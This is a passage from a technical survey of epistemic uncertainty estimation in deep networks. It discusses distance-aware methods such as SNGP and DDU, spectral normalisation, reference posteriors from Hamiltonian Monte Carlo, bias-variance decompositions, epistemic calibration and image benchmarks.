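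That split depends on the kernel's amplitude, the prior variance of the logits, which is 1 here. At an amplitude of 10, the unfamiliar mole's entropy would divide about equally between the two terms. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the amplitude on validation data from the familiar distribution, which contain no information about distant inputs. The epistemic term is still far higher for the unfamiliar mole than for the familiar one, so it can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but its absolute value means little.

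DDU's class probabilities don't change. The softmax layer classifies both moles as malignant with 97% confidence, and only the density, which is smaller by a factor of about 10²², indicates a problem. A system that reports the probabilities without the density is therefore still overconfident.

### Which of the four are second-order

Only SNGP and DUE give a distribution over class probability vectors, because a user can sample logits from their Gaussians without running the network again.

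| Method | Output for one input | Second-order distribution |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | One kernel value per class | No |
| SNGP | A Gaussian over the logits | Yes, unless the user keeps only the average |
| DUE | A Gaussian over the logits | Yes, unless the user keeps only the average |
| DDU | One class probability vector and one density | No |

Users often discard the second layer. Liu and colleagues report their 2022 results with the shrinkage formula, which returns one vector. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg list SNGP twice, once as a sampling method and once as a closed-form one. They group DUE with DUQ and DDU because all three need a single deterministic pass, but DUE's Gaussian process gives it a different kind of output from the other two.

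Mukhoti and colleagues object that SNGP cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, even with samples, because it does not model the covariance between the logits of different classes. DUE also uses an independent process for each class. The criticism is fair about accuracy, since errors in the covariances carry over to the epistemic term, but the decomposition can still be computed from any set of sampled vectors.

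### The minimax argument

Liu and colleagues gave distance awareness a theoretical basis in 2020 by modeling prediction as a game. A forecaster announces class probabilities for every possible input, and an adversary then picks the true probabilities. The adversary's choice must match the data distribution where training data exist but can be anything elsewhere. The forecaster tries to minimize the worst-case expected loss.

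Consider two classes and the Brier score. If the forecaster announces (0.9, 0.1) for an unfamiliar input, the adversary makes the second class certain and the loss is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. If the forecaster announces (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction is the unique best choice for K classes and for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and the log loss. The best overall prediction is therefore a mixture:

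$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar})+\tfrac1K\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

If the network predicts malignant with probability 0.95 and the mole is familiar with probability 0.6, the best probability to report is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Liu and colleagues prove that the best prediction depends on the probability that an input is familiar. This is weaker than their conclusion that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. They link that probability to distance only informally, and a network that estimated familiarity in some other way would do just as well.

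The result also concerns only the averaged prediction. A network that returned (0.5, 0.5) for every unfamiliar input, with no second-order spread, would be optimal. The theorem therefore supports SNGP's mean going to zero but does not show that its variance matters.

The adversarial assumption is also strong. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it requires unfamiliar inputs to be as misleading as possible and the classes to be entirely distinct. A pickup truck is unfamiliar to a classifier that has seen only ordinary trucks, but "truck" is still a much better guess than "frog", and a uniform prediction discards that information.

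Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the average distance (in the 2020 version, the average squared distance) from the input to the training data. Suppose half of the training data lie at −3 and half at 3. The average squared distance is 9 at the empty midpoint and 18 at a training point, so the midpoint counts as closer to the data than the training points do. The average unsquared distance is 3 at both places. A Gaussian process with a radial kernel, which they present as the model case, has a variance close to 1 at the midpoint and close to 0 at the training points, so it fails the definition as written. Distance to the nearest training points would match the intention better. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses the squared definition for an explicit second-order method, and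 proves under certain conditions that the method is distance-aware in both feature space and input space.

### Does spectral normalisation preserve the right distance?

The argument depends on a meaningful distance, such as similarity of meaning between two sentences, but spectral normalisation controls the ordinary distance between arrays of numbers. A photograph shifted by a few pixels may be far from the original by that measure and still show the same mole. A medically important change in the mole's border may alter only a few pixels. Liu and colleagues reply that the upper bound keeps features from reacting strongly to meaningless perturbations, but the same bound applies to every perturbation of a given size, meaningful or not.

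Networks used in practice don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The proof requires inputs and features of equal dimension, and α must be below 1 for the lower bound to be useful. Liu et al. set the limit on the spectral norm to 6 for their image network because tighter limits reduced accuracy. At α = 6, the factor 1 − α is negative, so the theorem gives no lower bound. Mukhoti et al. and van Amersfoort et al. use a limit of 3, for which the theorem gives no lower bound either.

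Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that batch normalisation, which rescales each internal channel, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in trained networks. They extend the limit to those layers, but note that the steps that reduce an image's resolution are not bi-Lipschitz. For the language model BERT, Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to only one layer near the output, since constraining the rest might have harmed the predictions.

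Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In the 2022 paper, they say that strictly preserving distances is impossible and probably undesirable, and they aim to preserve them approximately. They cite a 2021 analysis by Smith and colleagues, who concluded that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances for the low-frequency part of an image (its broad shapes and shading). Reversible networks can guarantee both bounds, but need much more memory and are hard to train.

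Spectral normalisation may help in practice even where the theorem does not apply. Liu and colleagues tested a 12-layer network with a Gaussian process output layer on a two-dimensional problem. Without spectral normalisation, the network's uncertainty still followed the boundary between the classes, but adding it made the uncertainty resemble that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

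Mukhoti and colleagues removed the normalisation from a 28-layer residual network and used the feature density to detect photographs from outside the training distribution. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Foreign data | AUROC without normalisation | AUROC with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
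| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |

They conclude that the residual connections matter more than the normalisation. Their network without residual connections detected house numbers with an AUROC of only about 0.89 after training on CIFAR-10, with or without normalisation. It also classified less accurately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the connections. The last row shows that the normalisation sometimes makes a real difference, although the theorem can't explain it.

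### The ambiguous digits

Most benchmark images have one obvious label, so a score that doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones can still perform well on them. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST to reveal this failure. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits, mixed the internal codes of two digits, and decoded the mixture into an image that might be, say, a 4 or a 9. They then drew several labels for each image from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers. The data set combines 60,000 such training images with the 60,000 ordinary ones.

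They trained three networks on this mixture and tested how well each distinguished the mixture's test digits from pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

| | LeNet (small, no residual connections) | VGG-16 (larger, no residual connections) | ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE on the digits | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| AUROC by softmax entropy | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.830 |
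| AUROC by feature density | 0.714 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

All three networks were about equally well calibrated on the digits. Softmax entropy was poor at detecting clothing in all three, because it was high for both clothing and ambiguous digits. Feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but only in the residual network.

The experiment's design somewhat favours this result. Mukhoti and colleagues excluded junk by removing generated images on which the members of an ensemble disagreed strongly, so the remaining ambiguous digits are ones for which classifiers have low epistemic uncertainty. Clothing is also easy to distinguish from digits, and the table includes no residual network without normalisation.

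A second experiment tested the scores in active learning. The researchers started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added labels for the five images with the highest uncertainty, from a pool with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. With 240 labels, selection by DDU's density gave a test accuracy of 70%. Selection by softmax entropy never got past about 50%, because it kept favouring ambiguous images, from which the network learned little. The mutual information of a three-member ensemble also worked well, while SNGP and DUQ did significantly worse than both DDU and the ensemble.

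Epistemic uncertainty should also fall as training data increase. When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, the average log density of test images rose from −1,715 to −325 and an ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.46 to 0.05, while softmax entropy showed no steady trend. Mukhoti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between negative log density and mutual information, but correlating just three pairs of averages gives the same value. Each training run also produces a new feature space, so densities from different networks are not on a common scale. With 1% of Dirty-MNIST, roughly 120 images per class, the average log density was about −2.7 × 10¹⁴. That is too few images to determine a covariance matrix over the 512 features of such a network.

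### Distance in the prior

Distance can also enter a Bayesian neural network through its prior. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, let the prior over the weights widen for inputs far from the training data:

$$p(w\mid x)=\mathcal N\bigl(0,\,(\sigma_0+d(x))^2 I\bigr),\qquad d(x)=e^{\phi}\,\min_i\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|$$

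Here f(x) is the feature vector from an already trained network, and the minimum is over the training inputs. Because d measures distance to the nearest training example, it avoids the problem with averages. At the training inputs d is zero, so the ordinary posterior is unchanged, and any of the usual approximations can be used to sample weights from it.

For a new input, the method reweights these samples by the ratio of the widened prior to the original one. With σ₀ = 1 and d(x) = 1, a one-weight network with w = 2 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with w = 0. A single parameter φ sets the strength of the effect, and the user tunes it after training to get the desired uncertainty far from the data.

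This gives a full second-order distribution that depends on distance, without changing training. However, if every sampled network gives an unfamiliar mole a probability of at least 0.95, so does every reweighted average of them. The distance is also computed from the features of an ordinary network, so an input whose features collapse onto those of a training example has d(x) = 0 and keeps the original prior.

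## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

A user can tune a distance-aware prior until the uncertainty far from the data looks right, but nobody knows the correct uncertainty for real photographs. A few research groups have therefore built a reference to compare against. Some sampled the posterior with an enormous amount of computation, and others retrained networks on many new datasets drawn from a known distribution.

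### Sampling the posterior for 60 million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer residual network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used no data augmentation, because a likelihood computed on randomly altered images has no clear meaning. Each sample took 70,248 small steps. They ran three chains from different random weights, discarding the first 50 samples and keeping 240 from each. The run took over 60 million epochs on 512 TPU chips, compared with 500 epochs for one ordinary network.

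No test can prove that a sampler has converged. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation across three pooled chains with the variation within a single chain. The ratio, ideally 1, was below 1.1 for 91% of the class probabilities on test images. It was far larger for some individual weights, so the chains were in different regions of weight space but made similar predictions.

They then compared methods that need less computation with the reference, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which both predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability vectors, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. The first row below compares one chain with the other two, which shows how much of the difference is sampling error.

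| | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
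| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

The ensemble was closer to the reference than mean-field inference was on every measure, and about as close as Langevin dynamics. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods that are called Bayesian. However, the ensemble had 50 members, ten times the usual number.

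Both measures use only the averaged prediction, so they don't test the spread. The one result about the spread is a set of plots for eight test images. On some of these images, the probability of the true class swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one posterior sample to the next, so the individual samples were overconfident although their average was well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the wide prior favours confident classifiers and that the data don't outweigh it. If so, the reference spread depends partly on the prior they chose.

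### The accurate posterior under shift

On corrupted photographs, the reference had the lowest accuracy in the table, slightly below that of a single network. Its accuracy fell to 44% under the heaviest pixelation, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the poor performance of Bayesian model averaging under covariate shift to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them multiply zero and don't affect the likelihood. They prove that the posterior of such a weight equals its prior if the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. Each posterior sample therefore gives these weights random values drawn from the prior. If a corrupted image sets 100 of these pixels to 1, and the prior variance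 is 0.1, the input to a hidden unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Ordinary training with weight decay drives the same weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation, such as two pixels that always have equal values. On images of digits with added brightness or fog, a convolutional Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian runs used a single chain of 100 samples, far fewer than the main study used. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

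The posterior is defensible here because the data contain no information about what a bright corner means. The problem is the prior, which gives substantial probability to large effects from corner pixels. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance for first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs don't vary, and it improved accuracy under shift.

The accurate posterior was not the best detector of unfamiliar images either. Izmailov and colleagues scored images by the confidence of its averaged prediction and obtained an AUROC of 0.881 for house numbers, against 0.853 for the ensemble and 0.991 for a score based on distance in feature space. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.857, 0.853 and 0.882. Closeness to the posterior is therefore a poor guide to how useful a method is, at least with standard Gaussian priors.

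### Comparing the spread itself

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference on small problems. Nearly every approximation had lower predictive variance than the reference but an equal or better test likelihood. Scores computed on the averaged prediction therefore did not reveal that the variance was too small.

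Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in classification in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, training a small network on the MNIST digits 0 to 7 with only 1,000 training images and 200 validation images. The unfamiliar inputs were the digits 8 and 9, white noise, and familiar digits corrupted by noise. The table gives the average epistemic term of the entropy decomposition.

| | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Epistemic term, correct predictions | Epistemic term, wrong predictions | Epistemic term, unfamiliar inputs |
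|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 92.4% | 0.246 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Ensemble of 80 | 92.5% | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| Short sampling run, anchored | 93.0% | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run | 93.6% | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

The ensemble's accuracy was within about a percentage point of the reference, but its epistemic term was between six and ten times too small. Adding 70 members hardly changed the epistemic term, so the shortfall doesn't come from small-sample bias in the estimate. The ratios between the columns were much closer to the reference. The ensemble's epistemic term was 12 times larger on unfamiliar inputs than on correct predictions, compared with 7 times for the reference. The ensemble may therefore work almost as well as the reference for ranking inputs, but it would badly mislead a user who reads its epistemic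 term as an amount of ignorance.

The anchored run is the method that Liang and colleagues propose. They centre the prior on the weights found by ordinary training, shrink its variance to a tenth, and sample for about as long as one network takes to train. This recovered about 60% of the reference spread. Without the anchor, an equally short run reached only 78% accuracy. However, the anchored method samples a different posterior from the reference, so similar results elsewhere are not guaranteed. All the figures also come from one network with one prior variance.

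Long sampling runs are becoming faster. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports speedups of up to ten times over a widely used sampler, with equal or better predictions and uncertainty estimates. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why sampling works in large networks.

Their simplest example is a network with M hidden units that computes βx, where β = Σ u_m v_m. If the data fix β, the function is completely determined, but each weight still has mean zero and a variance close to its prior variance. The covariance between u_m and v_m is β/M, which is 0.01 when β = 1 and M = 100. Kobialka and colleagues used up to 10 million posterior samples and found that the posterior of a pair of weights becomes smoother and less fragmented as a network gains redundant units. The spread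 of individual weights is therefore a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, and comparisons have to use predictions.

### Errors that all members share

A perfect posterior sample shows only what Bayes' rule implies for a given prior and network. Measuring how far its predictions are from the truth requires data from a known distribution. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use such data to argue that epistemic uncertainty estimates are fundamentally incomplete.

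Suppose a researcher could repeat the whole procedure, each time with a new training set and a new random seed. Let p be the true class probabilities for an input, p̂ the prediction of one trained network, and p̄ the centre of these predictions. The expected log loss then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\hat p)\bigr]}_{\text{variance}}$$

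For log loss, the centre in the bias-variance decomposition is the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled to sum to one. Bias and variance are both epistemic, because both come from not knowing the true class probabilities p. Disagreement among an ensemble's members measures the variance but not the bias.

Suppose a kind of mole is malignant 90% of the time, and training gives a predicted probability of malignancy of 0.5 in half of all runs and 0.2 in the other half. The centre of these predictions is 1/3. The expected loss of 1.56 bits consists of 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, 1.02 of bias and 0.08 of variance. An ensemble with equal numbers of both kinds of member would give estimates of 0.86 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.07 of epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate is almost twice the true value, and the epistemic estimate omits nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty.

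Bias doesn't always inflate the aleatoric estimate in classification. If every member gives 0.95 to a mole that is malignant half the time, the estimate is 0.29 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. In regression, where Jiménez and colleagues ran their experiments, the effect goes only one way. Each network there predicts a mean f̂(x) and a noise variance σ̂²(x), and the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error:

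$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)]=\sigma^2(x)+\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2$$

If the true mean is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.01 and every member predicts 0.1, the network learns a noise variance of 0.17.

The simulated data follow y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with variance x⁴. The curve is hard to learn on the left, where there is almost no noise, and smooth on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the curve on the left. Its members agreed with one another, so epistemic uncertainty was low, and their noise estimates included their errors.

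Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks with different seeds on each to obtain a reference for the variance. The variance over all 200 networks splits into a part due to the seed and a part due to the data. The table gives each method's average epistemic variance for two sizes of training set.

| | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
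| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble recovered about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 points and a third with 500. Its average bias with 100 points was 0.147, so its average squared bias was at least 0.022, three times the variance it estimated.

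Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Laplace gave estimates 52 and 103 times too large with 100 points, although Jiménez and colleagues, who report these figures, write that the estimates of all the methods fall systematically below the reference. They attribute the high Bayesian values to a failure to learn the function. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sampler's noise estimates were also far off, and it drew only 200 samples, so this run is weak evidence about the exact posterior. Jiménez and colleagues' advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles and dropout better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Laplace.

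The same group repeated the comparison on real records of New York taxi trips. They split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. Across all 500 networks, the variance of the predicted log duration averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random seed. A deep ensemble trained on one part gave a variance of 0.0083. It thus captured most of the seed's contribution and missed most or all of the data's, which fits Jain and Bates's finding for classifiers. An ensemble trained on resampled data did no better, with 0.0082.

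The reference variance also excludes errors common to all 200 or 500 networks, because they share one design and one training procedure. Measuring this bias requires the true function. The simulation provides that function, but the only distance-based method it included was a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs, with no learned features, so it doesn't test SNGP, DUE or DDU.

### Epistemic calibration

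Hoarau's epistemic calibration is a weaker requirement than agreement with the truth on every input. With two classes, it requires only that, among inputs given the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency of the first class equals the mean of that distribution. His theorem that the spread adds no information about the label once the mean is known follows almost immediately. Among inputs whose reported distributions have a mean of 0.7, the first class occurs 70% of the time whatever the variance. Conversely, if high spread predicts errors among inputs with the same mean, the mean must be wrong for some of them. Hoarau presents the theorem as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues. A calibrated model cannot express bias through its spread, but a user can still test whether its reports are reliable on average.

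His error measure, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), groups test inputs whose members' predictions are similar. In each group it compares the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency with the average reported variance:

$$\mathrm{EECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}_m(B_s)\bigr)^2-\overline{\mathrm{Var}}(B_s)\right|$$

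Here acc is the observed frequency of the first class in group B_s, conf_m is member m's average probability for that class, and the last term is the average reported variance. Hoarau proves that, if the frequencies vary smoothly, the measure converges to the true error as the numbers of test inputs, members and groups grow.

If r is the observed frequency, the members' average squared distance from r equals (r − mean)² plus the variance. Subtracting the reported variance leaves only (r − mean)², so the true error doesn't depend on the size of the spread. A single calibrated network with no spread would score zero, as would a method that gave every image a probability of 0.1 when the class makes up a tenth of the data. The true error can reveal wrong means that ordinary calibration averages away, but not whether the spread is too large or too small.

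In the toy experiment, the two classes were overlapping Gaussian clouds and the training set had ten points. Bayesian logistic regression, whose assumptions fit this problem, was almost perfectly calibrated. The deep ensemble was also good, although its spread and its errors peaked in slightly different regions. Random forests were the worst of the methods that produce a second-order distribution. Their error fell from 0.07 with ten training points to 0.007 with more than 50. A score based on distance to class centroids was high in all four corners of the plane, including places where the labels were easy to predict.

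Hoarau compressed the CIFAR-10 images with an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) and set ten tasks of the form "cat or not". All the classifiers used the compressed features.

| | EECE over the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| DropConnect (switches off single weights at random) | 0.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00–0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00–0.01 |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 0.01 |
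| Random forest | 0.03–0.04 |
| Distance to class centroids | 0.05–0.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.08–0.09 |
| Likelihood from nearby points | 0.13–0.15 |

Hoarau singles out the two dropout methods, but the ensemble was hardly worse. The measure is a squared gap, so a value of 0.01 means the probabilities are off by about 0.1. Rounding to two decimal places therefore hides most differences between the good methods. Always answering "not a cat" is right 90% of the time, and most of the methods had accuracies near that level, so the tasks were not demanding.

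The bottom three rows are weak evidence against distance-based methods. To get a spread from their scores, Hoarau drew samples from a normal distribution with the score as its variance. He states that this doesn't reflect the scores' intended meaning and that he includes these rows only for illustration. With a predicted probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, for example, 48% of the draws lie outside the range from 0 to 1.

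The sampling probably explains much of the bad result, because draws made separately for each image average out within a group, while the reported variance does not. For the likelihood method, an error of 0.14 would require probabilities that are wrong by about 0.37, yet its ordinary ECE was at most 0.09. The centroid method also left out the neural network that DUQ uses to learn its features.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

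Even without a reference value, researchers can check whether uncertainty changes in the expected direction. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected average epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data, rise with larger networks, and be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

Ensembles of ten 18-layer residual networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. With a thousand or more training images, their estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as data were added. With fewer than a thousand, it rose as data were added and was about the same for correctly and wrongly classified images, so it was least informative about the ensembles' errors when data were scarcest.

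Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both the size of networks with two hidden layers and the amount of training data, using ensembles of ten and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST the epistemic term fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10 it collapsed for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected a peak. This collapse is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, because larger networks were somewhat more accurate on a given training set size. Kirsch, who had independently observed the collapse in 2021, reports that it also occurs in large vision models.

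Adding data can raise the epistemic term for a particular data set, even if the data come from the assumed prior and model. It can't raise the term on average in that case, because more data can't raise the average entropy of the Bayesian prediction and doesn't change the average entropy of the true model's prediction. Take the one-weight mole classifier with a prior of 96% on w = 0 and 2% each on w = −2 and w = 2. At x = 1 the epistemic term is 0.02 bits before any data. After five malignant moles at x = 1 it is 0.09 bits, because w = 2 has become a plausible alternative to w = 0.

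Researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to rise with network size because more parameters seem to allow more ways to fit the data. In Kobialka and colleagues' linear example, extra hidden units add weights but no new functions. Fellaji and Pennerath had no posterior samples to compare with, so their experiments can't show whether the hole is an error of the approximations or also occurs in the exact posterior.

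Fellaji and Pennerath's detection results don't depend on these expectations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used the epistemic term to separate its test photographs from images of house numbers. The AUROC was below 0.5, worse than chance, for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, epistemic uncertainty tended to be lower for the house numbers than for the photographs. The hole explains the failure of the large networks, but Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for that of the small ones.

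## Benchmarks on standard image datasets

Few research groups can sample a posterior for 60 million epochs, and none can do so for every new method. Most comparisons therefore use standard image datasets and judge second-order uncertainty by how well it identifies misclassified images or images unlike the training data. These benchmarks use larger networks than the simulations did, but they leave many choices to the experimenter, some of which affect the results as much as the method does.

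### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues released the broadest recent comparison in November 2026 with their software package probly. They evaluated 23 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with three runs each. For CIFAR-10 they trained an 18-layer residual network from scratch. For ImageNet they took a 50-layer residual network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 20 more epochs, much as a 2024 ImageNet benchmark of 19 methods had done. They generally took each method's hyperparameters from the paper that introduced it. The deep ensemble had ten members, and the mean-field Bayesian network drew 100 weight samples.

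The detection tests use "near" foreign images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't. For CIFAR-10, the near set is CIFAR-100, and the far score averages over handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the near score averages over SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's own. NINCO has 5,879 images, which its makers inspected one by one because earlier foreign sets had contained ImageNet objects by mistake. The far score averages over textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

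The selective prediction columns below show the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates when images are ranked by total uncertainty. The other columns show the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images by epistemic uncertainty. DUQ has no ImageNet result.

| | ImageNet: selective prediction | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: selective prediction | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
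|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
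| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| DUQ | – | – | – | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 |

The deep ensemble is the only method in the table that beats the single network in every column, but its lead is often small. On ImageNet's far set, the ensemble and Laplace are level, about 0.04 ahead of the single network, while the mean-field network and SNGP have no advantage over it. On the near set, the ensemble leads the single network by only 0.006.

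The methods' scores are even closer on selective prediction. On ImageNet, the single network beats most of the methods designed to improve on it. DDU's score there doesn't reflect its density, because probly uses softmax entropy for this task. The CIFAR-10 scores are close because the networks classify nearly every image correctly, but the differences are large relative to the few errors. Averaged over all rejection rates, the error is 0.30% for the ensemble, 0.68% for Laplace, 0.86% for SNGP and 1.79% for the mean-field network.

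A model can also score well on selective prediction even when its second-order distribution fails completely. Hofman and colleagues tested a lightweight ensemble whose ten members share every layer except the last. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.994 for selective prediction, slightly above the single network, but its epistemic term detected out-of-distribution images no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.502 on the near set and 0.498 on the far sets.

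### DDU on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet

Mukhoti and colleagues introduced DDU and reported that it matched a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty and outperformed SNGP and DUQ. The CIFAR-10 columns support this, with DDU within 0.002 of the ensemble on the near set, slightly ahead of it on the far sets, and well above SNGP and DUQ on both. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg also rate DDU, DUQ and DUE as top-tier detectors of foreign data.

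On ImageNet's near set, DDU ranks last in the table with an AUROC of 0.681, which is 0.096 below that of the single network it is meant to improve. The standard deviation over the three runs is only 0.012. On the far set, however, DDU beats the single network by 0.019. The density evidently detects a close-up of fabric more easily than an animal that resembles one of ImageNet's classes.

Hofman and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the number of images per class may be part of the reason. A network of this type has 2,048 features and ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so DDU's covariance matrix for each class cannot have full rank. The Gaussian then has no density until the matrix is adjusted, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal, and the scores depend on that adjustment. By contrast, CIFAR-10 has about 4,500 images per class for 512 features.

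Another likely cause is that the training task may not require the features that distinguish an unseen class from a similar training class, as Li and colleagues demonstrated with cats and dogs.

Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU to users who need an efficient method. Their results support this on CIFAR-10 and for images very unlike the training data. On ImageNet, however, the plain network was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs close to the training classes, and it needs no extra work.

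### One pretrained checkpoint

All ten members of the ImageNet ensemble start from the same downloaded weights and differ only through the randomness of the training updates, so it is not a deep ensemble in the original sense. Fort and colleagues found that networks from separate random starts disagree much more than networks sampled around one solution. After only twenty epochs from a common start, the members are probably still close together, so the ensemble's ImageNet figures may understate what ten independent networks would achieve. The ensemble's lead over the single network on near images is 0.029 on CIFAR-10, where the members trained from scratch, and 0.006 on ImageNet. The data sets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

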